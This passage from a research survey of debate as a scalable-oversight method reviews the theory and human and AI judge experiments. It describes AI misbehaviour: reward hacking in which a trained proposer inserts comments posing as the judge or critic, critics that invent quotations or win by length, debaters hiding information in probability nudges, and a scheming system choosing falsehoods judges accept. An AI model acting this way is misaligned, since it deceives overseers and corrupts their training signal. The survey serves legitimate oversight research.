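For example, suppose neither system can factor a 600-digit number that is the product of two different primes. Alice argues that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors, up to its square root, into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't show him which range contains the factor. A judge who accepts the test can settle this question, but most questions have no such test.

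The judge can't side with Bob whenever Bob doubts a long argument, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same. Letting each debater see the other's internal activity, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would make deliberate lies easy to discover, but it doesn't help here because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### Making honesty affordable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocol requires explicit instructions for reaching the answer, which may call for human judgements. An honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to follow the instructions, and can win even against an opponent with vastly more. Alice carries out the instructions step by step, and Bob can object as soon as a step is wrong. In the factoring example, Alice would have to follow a feasible procedure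 for showing that a range is empty, instead of just asserting it.

The 2018 method failed for simulations with random events, because Alice could choose a series of individually plausible events that led to a very unlikely result. A later version has both debaters contribute to each random number, so neither controls the outcome.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it may be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version with random events, in which the judge settles an objection by sampling the disputed step 192*d*² log 100 times. Here *d* is about 150*K*, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. Even with *K* = 1, this comes to tens of millions of samples. Constants in proofs are often far larger than practice requires, so this is not an estimate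 of how many samples a real debate would need.

Under this protocol, the judge must understand the disputed step and the instructions that apply to it. The protocol covers fewer problems than the original was meant to cover, because many claims have no feasible set of instructions. It also treats human judgements as the standard of correctness, so it offers no protection if people misjudge a step.

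In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to say that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. For the argument with 1,000 steps, Bob no longer has to find the flaw and could instead give each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is wrong without being able to tell which step is flawed.

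However, small errors in the estimates can decide the outcome. When a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, raising every estimate from 99.9% to 100% turns a doubtful conclusion into a certain one. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. Its guarantee also holds only on average, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. The guarantee would offer little protection if those were the questions where misleading people best served a scheming system's goals.

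Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim to examine further.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. If she says that 66 do, and in fact most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. If Alice says that only 50 papers do, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob's chance may be only 1 in 50. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

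Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity, *ρ*, that is about 4 for the claim of 66 papers and 50 for the claim of 50 papers. If every level of the debate has sensitivity *ρ*, Bob has at least a 1 in *ρ^d* chance of reaching a false claim after *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would be enough for a 95% chance of reaching a false claim at least once. An exhaustive search with 99 subclaims at every level would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Much of the saving in the theorem about 20 bits came from assuming an all-powerful Bob who knew exactly where to point.

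The judge here needs to understand the final subclaim, such as whether a particular paper is sound. The judge also needs to understand how the argument fits together, such as why a majority of sound papers would justify the assumption.

An argument with 1,000 essential steps has a *ρ* of 1,000, so the obfuscated argument loses because it is too fragile, even though no one has found the flaw. A true claim also loses if its only known argument is equally fragile. Long mathematical proofs often have this form, because one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater but relies on a related condition, that the result of the computation stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

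### Judges who make mistakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. According to a summary of the paper, debate still needs training that explores enough possible strategies, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and good human input.

The last requirement is harder to meet when people make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models a human judge as a source of answers that vary by chance and may also be systematically wrong. Collecting more answers reduces the random errors. If judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 99% of the time, but if they share a misconception, adding judges makes the wrong answer look more certain. A protocol can allow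 for a small fraction of systematic errors, but someone has to decide how large a fraction to assume, a question Wei Dai raised in the comments.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people judge. They name biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision. Early evidence on debate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), however, judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

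A judge's mistakes can do more damage when its verdicts are also the training signal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that an honest winning strategy may exist without the systems ever learning it, because they initially don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which the systems would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but in which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k*. If *d* is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each attempt, the error rate can instead approach the rate of faulty feedback.

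These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them. They show that a judge who understands the last step almost every time may still provide a poor training signal.

The same paper finds cases where competing debaters can't learn at all, but cooperating ones learn after a constant number of mistakes. But cooperation is hard to reconcile with the purpose of debate. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for honesty because the systems could agree on a consistent set of lies. In the later paper, the cooperating debaters both aim for the correct answer, which an overseer can't assume they will do.

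People can also know the right check but carry it out badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this problem with one AI instead of two debaters. A person chooses details to check, the AI supplies them, and the person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. For example, a conference organiser could test the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing them with speaker and room records. If there are 40 requirements and at least one is violated, each check has at least a 1 in 40 chance of finding a violation, provided the organiser makes no mistakes. The AI's explanation of its schedule might help the organiser choose what to check, but it doesn't count as evidence.

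Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency. The organiser must understand the requirement and be able to compare two entries, but doesn't need to know how the AI built the schedule.

More checks also create more opportunities for human error. Suppose each check has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, and the person wrongly fails a sound detail 2% of the time. If the checks are independent, 11 of them reduce the probability of accepting a false claim to about 4%, but a true claim passes all 11 only about 80% of the time. A tired reviewer might do better with fewer checks, or with smaller, easier ones.

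Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for imperfect reviewers, but only if there are known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer carries it out wrongly. Random selection can provide the first limit for a conference schedule. Both limits are much harder to know for a judgement about whether a research result matters. Their simulations used AI models in place of people, so they don't show how reliable human reviewers are.

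### True evidence that steers the judge

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may form a misleading impression of the subject. A debater often has many ways to win honestly, and can choose which true statements to make and in what order. For example, a debater could prove that a company analysed a drug trial correctly by choosing evidence that also makes the drug seem safer than it is. The verdict on the analysis would be correct, but the judge might then make a bad decision about the drug.

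Holland and colleagues study a simplified form of this problem in doubly-efficient debate. Alice, one of the debaters, reports a probability at each step, and the judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies. Alice can nudge her reports up or down within that margin to convey information unrelated to the question. These nudges don't change who wins, but the total information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result doesn't show that this information would change people's beliefs.

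Understanding the disputed step does not protect the judge from selective evidence. The judge needs broader knowledge of the subject to notice what a debater has left out, and debate was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Holland and colleagues propose having the opposing debater look for small biases that persist over several rounds. This would restrict the kind of hidden communication they studied, but it would give the judge more work.

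## What happened when people judged AI debates and AI advisers

Theorems about debate start from assumptions about how often the judge is wrong. Since 2022, researchers have measured this by asking people to judge debates on questions with known answers.

Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%, the same as chance. Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, so consultancy tests whether a judge can spot bad advice and is a poor measure of how useful advice is in general.

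### Experiments with a hidden story

The first results were disappointing. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges short human-written arguments for competing answers to hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. The arguments did not help the judges answer correctly, whether they lasted one turn or two. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read the story but hid it from the judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were human, but not when they were AI.

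In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges, and got much better results from AI debaters. They trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Each judge received 47 questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, each with two possible answers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo had the full story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words between them. A program checked their quotations against the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the verified ones.

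People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions, so debate made up for most of what the judges were missing. (Readers would probably have scored a little higher on the questions in this experiment, because Khan and colleagues had removed ambiguous ones.)

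Debates most often led to the wrong verdict because the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen weak quotations. In consultancy, judges most often reached the wrong verdict because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent who has read the story can find such quotations much more easily than a judge who hasn't. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

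Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive advisers led to less accurate verdicts. The debate result is encouraging for the plan to train debaters by rewarding them for winning, although in this experiment the debater with the right answer could always quote the story.

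### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had strong views on the subject. They used 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, on matters such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each judge gave an initial answer, then questioned either two debaters or one adviser over three rounds. The debaters and advisers were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite.

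Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The small drop in consultancies understates how much the judges relied on the adviser. Their final answer agreed with the adviser's in 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 63% of those where the adviser was wrong. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept their answer in only 49% of sessions.

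Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it by about seven points for mainstream judges and raised it by five for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap comes from consultancy making them less accurate.

In the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people also judged claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate the participants' backgrounds and beliefs did better still, scoring 78.5% after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without those instructions.

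### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten subjects that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on these subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and collected judgements from 507 participants. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable.

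Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants had to decide between these claims from the arguments alone, because the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each participant judged one debate or questioned one adviser.

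The researchers wanted to see how often debate corrects people who are wrong and how often it misleads people who are right, so they needed enough of both. They first asked each participant to choose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. If too many participants held one belief, the researchers removed some of that group's responses at random. This left 47 people with the true general belief and 45 with the false one in the main debate condition, compared with 48 and 32 in consultancy.

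Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and did both again at the end. In one condition, the final choice was about a different question on the same subject.

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
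| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

When the question stayed the same, debate changed 19 people's answers from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). With a single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. If the adviser was right in half the sessions, these participants accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice, so their approval was little evidence that the advice was right.

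Even after a debate, people were not very accurate. Of the 92 people, 53 (57.6%) chose the right answer from two options, where guessing would average 50%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. If these verdicts were the training signal, as in the original debate proposal, 42.4% of them would reward the debater with the false answer.

Much of the improvement came from people who started below chance. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief and to sound as plausible as the true one. Before the debate, people with the false general belief chose the right specific statement 20% of the time, compared with 62% for those with the true belief. After the debate, these figures rose to 44% and 70%, so people with the false belief improved more but were still wrong more often than right.

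The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The debate group finished nine points ahead, but the groups are so small that a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points. Comparing improvements instead would unfairly favour debate, because the debate group started ten points lower.

Two other groups read debates individually before discussing them. Their accuracy after reading rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was statistically significant. When these groups are combined with the main debate group, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people. This gain is smaller than the headline result but is probably a better estimate of how much reading a debate improves accuracy.

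### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups could judge more accurately than individuals. They sorted existing answers into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 45 groups, or 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the vote was right in 47 groups, or 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debates. This was the highest accuracy of any procedure with human judges, but a difference of two groups is too small to show that the weighting helped.

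Voting should improve accuracy somewhat. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 61.3% of the time. Shared misconceptions limit the benefit, as in Irving's model of human error. The weighted vote was right 44% of the time in groups where most members had started with the false general belief, compared with 86% in the other groups.

Discussion didn't help either. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, a person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

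### What confidence predicted

Judges who are often wrong can still be useful if they have low confidence when they are wrong. An overseer could accept their confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their verdicts after debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the overseer would accept about 650, of which about 39 would be wrong. If anything, the judges were underconfident.

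Confidence was less useful in the other two experiments. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. An overseer who applied this threshold to 1,000 verdicts would accept 276, of which 69 would be wrong, and would have to find experts for the other 724.

Rahman and colleagues scored judges' stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have done better by always saying 50%. They were overconfident in both cases.

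In the study by Carro and colleagues, a single adviser also increased judges' confidence from 57 to 73, a larger increase than debate produced, without improving their accuracy. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether an AI adviser had helped them would probably get a misleading answer.

### Whether corrections carried over

A person who understands why an answer is right should be able to apply that reason to a related question. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject. For example, after the debate about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

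They answered 58.4% of the related questions correctly, about the same as the 57.6% in the main debate condition. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing and the difference between the two debate conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Even a clear result would reveal little about comprehension. The researchers required each debater to argue from one of the general statements throughout. A participant who ended up believing that Concorde had carried passengers could answer the question about the accident from that one fact, without understanding anything about aviation policy. An audit like the one Bodkin and colleagues propose would test comprehension better.

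### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
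| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts humans with weaker AI models in how much they improved, but most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debates. These AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so debate had little to add and could still mislead them.

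The order of the arguments also strongly affected the verdicts of the three small models at the bottom of the table. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A developer who used such a model as a judge would need to present every debate in both orders and discard verdicts that changed.

To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers instructed some AI judges to treat the false general statement as true. In this condition, debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further from the truth, from 13.1% to 8.1%, but moved Gemini 2.5 Pro closer to it, from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The experiment may therefore have measured how each model handled conflicting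 instructions.

Panels of AI judges had a problem with conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that used different models and assumed different backgrounds. It isn't clear whether the different models or the different backgrounds helped.

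### Missing information and missing comprehension

After a debate, judges reached the right verdict about 88% of the time in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 70% in the one by Rahman and colleagues, and 58% in the one by Carro and colleagues. The Khan result, the oldest of the three, is the most impressive but also the easiest to explain without any improvement in the judges' understanding.

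Those judges had an information gap, because they lacked a text that the debaters could read. If the question is whether a ship's captain lied about the cargo, one debater can quote a passage in which the captain admits it, and the program confirms that the passage is in the story. The judge then knows the answer and understands it as well as a reader would. People who could read the story scored 89%, so the judges were capable of answering most of these questions once they saw the right passage.

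A judge with a comprehension gap can have all the relevant material and still be unable to tell whether the work is right. Having every page of a proof isn't enough to find the mistake in it if the mathematics is unfamiliar. Similarly, a person reviewing AI-written code can read every line but may not see what the lines do together. A debater that quotes a line gives the reviewer nothing new. To help, it has to explain why the line matters, and the reviewer has to be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

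Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to information, and that future systems may also reason better than their judges. They also expect their result to depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and a judge without the text couldn't tell.

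Something close to this happened in the debates about unfamiliar science. The debater with the false statement about American policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and participants had no verified source to settle the matter. But the problem was still mostly a lack of information, since anyone with an encyclopedia could look up Concorde. Carro and colleagues say their questions were difficult because of their specialised content and did not require long chains of reasoning. So the drop from 88% to 57.6% doesn't measure what happens when judges lack comprehension. It more likely shows that debate works much better when the judge has some evidence that neither debater can fake.

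Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges, who then worked through dozens of questions, while Carro and colleagues recruited people online to judge one debate each. Carro and colleagues also made sure about half of their participants started with a false belief. No experiment has changed only one of these things, so nobody knows how much each matters.

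### Systems beyond human experts

Like the sandwiching experiments, these studies used questions with known answers. Readers of the stories had agreed on the right answers, scientists had published evidence on the COVID-19 claims, and Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources (though no specialist checked them). Human experts could therefore have established every truth the debaters had to defend. Judges might do as well when the debaters know more than any expert, but these experiments provide no direct evidence that they would.

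The researchers also assigned the false answers instead of letting the debaters choose them. Carro and colleagues note that this tests how judges do on average, not in the worst case. A scheming system could choose the falsehoods that judges are most likely to accept.

Developers had also trained the models in these experiments to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The debates were also too short to raise some of the difficulties that worry theorists, such as having to judge an argument with a thousand steps and a flaw that neither debater can find.

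The studies with human judges also don't show how accuracy changes as the capability gap between debaters and judges grows. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters, but measured the effect with AI judges. Carro and colleagues used the same debaters throughout. They suspect that debate helps most when the gap is neither very small nor very large, because it helped judges close to the debaters in ability very little and made the smallest models less accurate. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because the gap was presumably largest for them and debate still improved their accuracy. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative, since they never varied the gap directly and people differ from AI models in many other ways.

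## Weaker AI judges and a widening capability gap

To measure how oversight changes as the capability gap grows, researchers need judges of different abilities to judge the same debates. This is easy with AI models because researchers can swap in a weaker judge and leave everything else unchanged. Model judges also cost little. In a 2026 experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, an AI model judged about 50,000 short debates on each question for roughly $3 a question. A person spending five minutes on each debate would need about two years of full-time work to judge the debates on one question.

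Experiments with weaker AI judges don't show whether people could follow the same arguments. The judges and debaters also tend to have similar designs and training, so they may share knowledge and blind spots that a person and a superhuman system would not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same debates improved human accuracy but had mixed effects on AI judges, so a weak model may be a poor substitute for a person.

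### Judges who can see the whole question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the early experiments, with nine tasks and about five million model calls. Copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each other, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could, as in Khan and colleagues' work. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material, so a judge's only disadvantage was lower ability.

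Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but comparing it with a judge answering alone is a better test. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate beat this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, though letting the judge read the text worked even better. Without hidden information, the results on text questions were mixed. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, both did worse with a debate than alone. Of the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037), but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not (p = 0.1).

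Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for an answer it had chosen. Judges found these advisers equally convincing whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

These models are now dated, but a newer study also found that debate did little for weak judges when no information was hidden from them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges answered expert-level questions correctly 49.2% of the time after debates. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two AI advisers could change their minds and worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

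That improvement depends on the advisers being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. Their analysis also implies that when the advisers usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mostly on them and very little on the judge, so the judge's approval adds little information.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a less adversarial form of debate. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether to agree and gives its reasons. A weaker judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

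The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solved alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
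| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. If 61% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but scores 38 out of 100. The three large gains were statistically significant, although the gain on code shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions (*f* fell) and rejected about as many right ones as before (*s* hardly changed).

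Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, this conclusion is a plausible hypothesis, and the results can't show how much each condition matters separately.

To benefit from a critic, the judge therefore seems to need enough ability to evaluate an objection once someone has raised it, even if it can't solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still gained a lot from the critic, whereas gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and gained almost nothing, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the arguments, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes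 when they tried to check them.

The team later tested the Qwen and gpt-oss pairings on about 740 mathematics problems. Adding a critic raised the score from 54 to 69 for the stronger Qwen pairing and from 68 to 75 for gpt-oss, with no clear benefit for the weakest pairing. But gpt-oss-20B also scored 75 when it read the solution without any arguments, so for gpt-oss the critic only offset the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence.

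### Something to check or testimony to accept

Suppose a critic claims that a sorting program fails when a list contains the same number twice. The judge can verify the objection by working through the program with the list 3, 3, 1, or treat it as testimony and reject the program without checking. Either way, the judge rejects the program if the bug is real, but only a judge who checks would notice if the critic had made it up.

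Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. After full debates, the judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairings, the rate was lower with a critic than without one, falling from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These judges apparently let the critic's opinion replace their own checks.

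Even the high rates don't show that the stronger judges were independent, because the review covered only correct verdicts. The team later found that the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing labelled about 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since a good critic makes mistakes mainly on hard problems. But the team concluded that judges were probably agreeing with the critic without checking much of the time, despite instructions to check.

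In all three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer could have got nearly the same score by asking the critic directly for a verdict. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic is mistaken or dishonest, which is where the evidence for these judges is weakest.

Longer exchanges made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. These exchanges were probably too short to test whether debate narrows disputes, as its theory requires.

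### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts can reward them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and picking those the judge rated highest. On programming questions, selecting more strongly for the judge's rating produced solutions that won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques as well brought no measurable further gain. The main experiment used only 28 questions.

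Two studies in 2026 trained debaters on mathematics problems. In one, Wells and colleagues used a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to emphatically condemn every solution. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, presumably because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning. A system can therefore get better at a task while the judge's verdicts become less informative.

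*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with harder problems and more capable models. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to convince a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. It reached 77.3% when they instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

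The critic made a more important difference after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

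Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began earlier in training, but letting the proposer answer the critic almost restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge. This is the best evidence in these studies that more assistance can compensate for a weaker judge. The debates were less reassuring because the critic invented quotations and the proposer responded with accusations in capital letters.

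Success also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In another test, they trained critics using the answer key. The critics soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when they had to convince the judge. The judge's limits seem to have held the critics back more than any lack of knowledge did.

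Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect AI judges to provide the training signal for many tasks, partly because a single attempt can be millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Auditors can check mathematics answers against an answer key, but open-ended research has no key, so they would need another way to tell good work from bad.

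### Four games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how fast oversight fails as the gap grows. They treated it as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past the guard, and rated the players with Elo, a system from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

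1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. A guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins about 91%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as a guard and one as an opponent. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the guard's.

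| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
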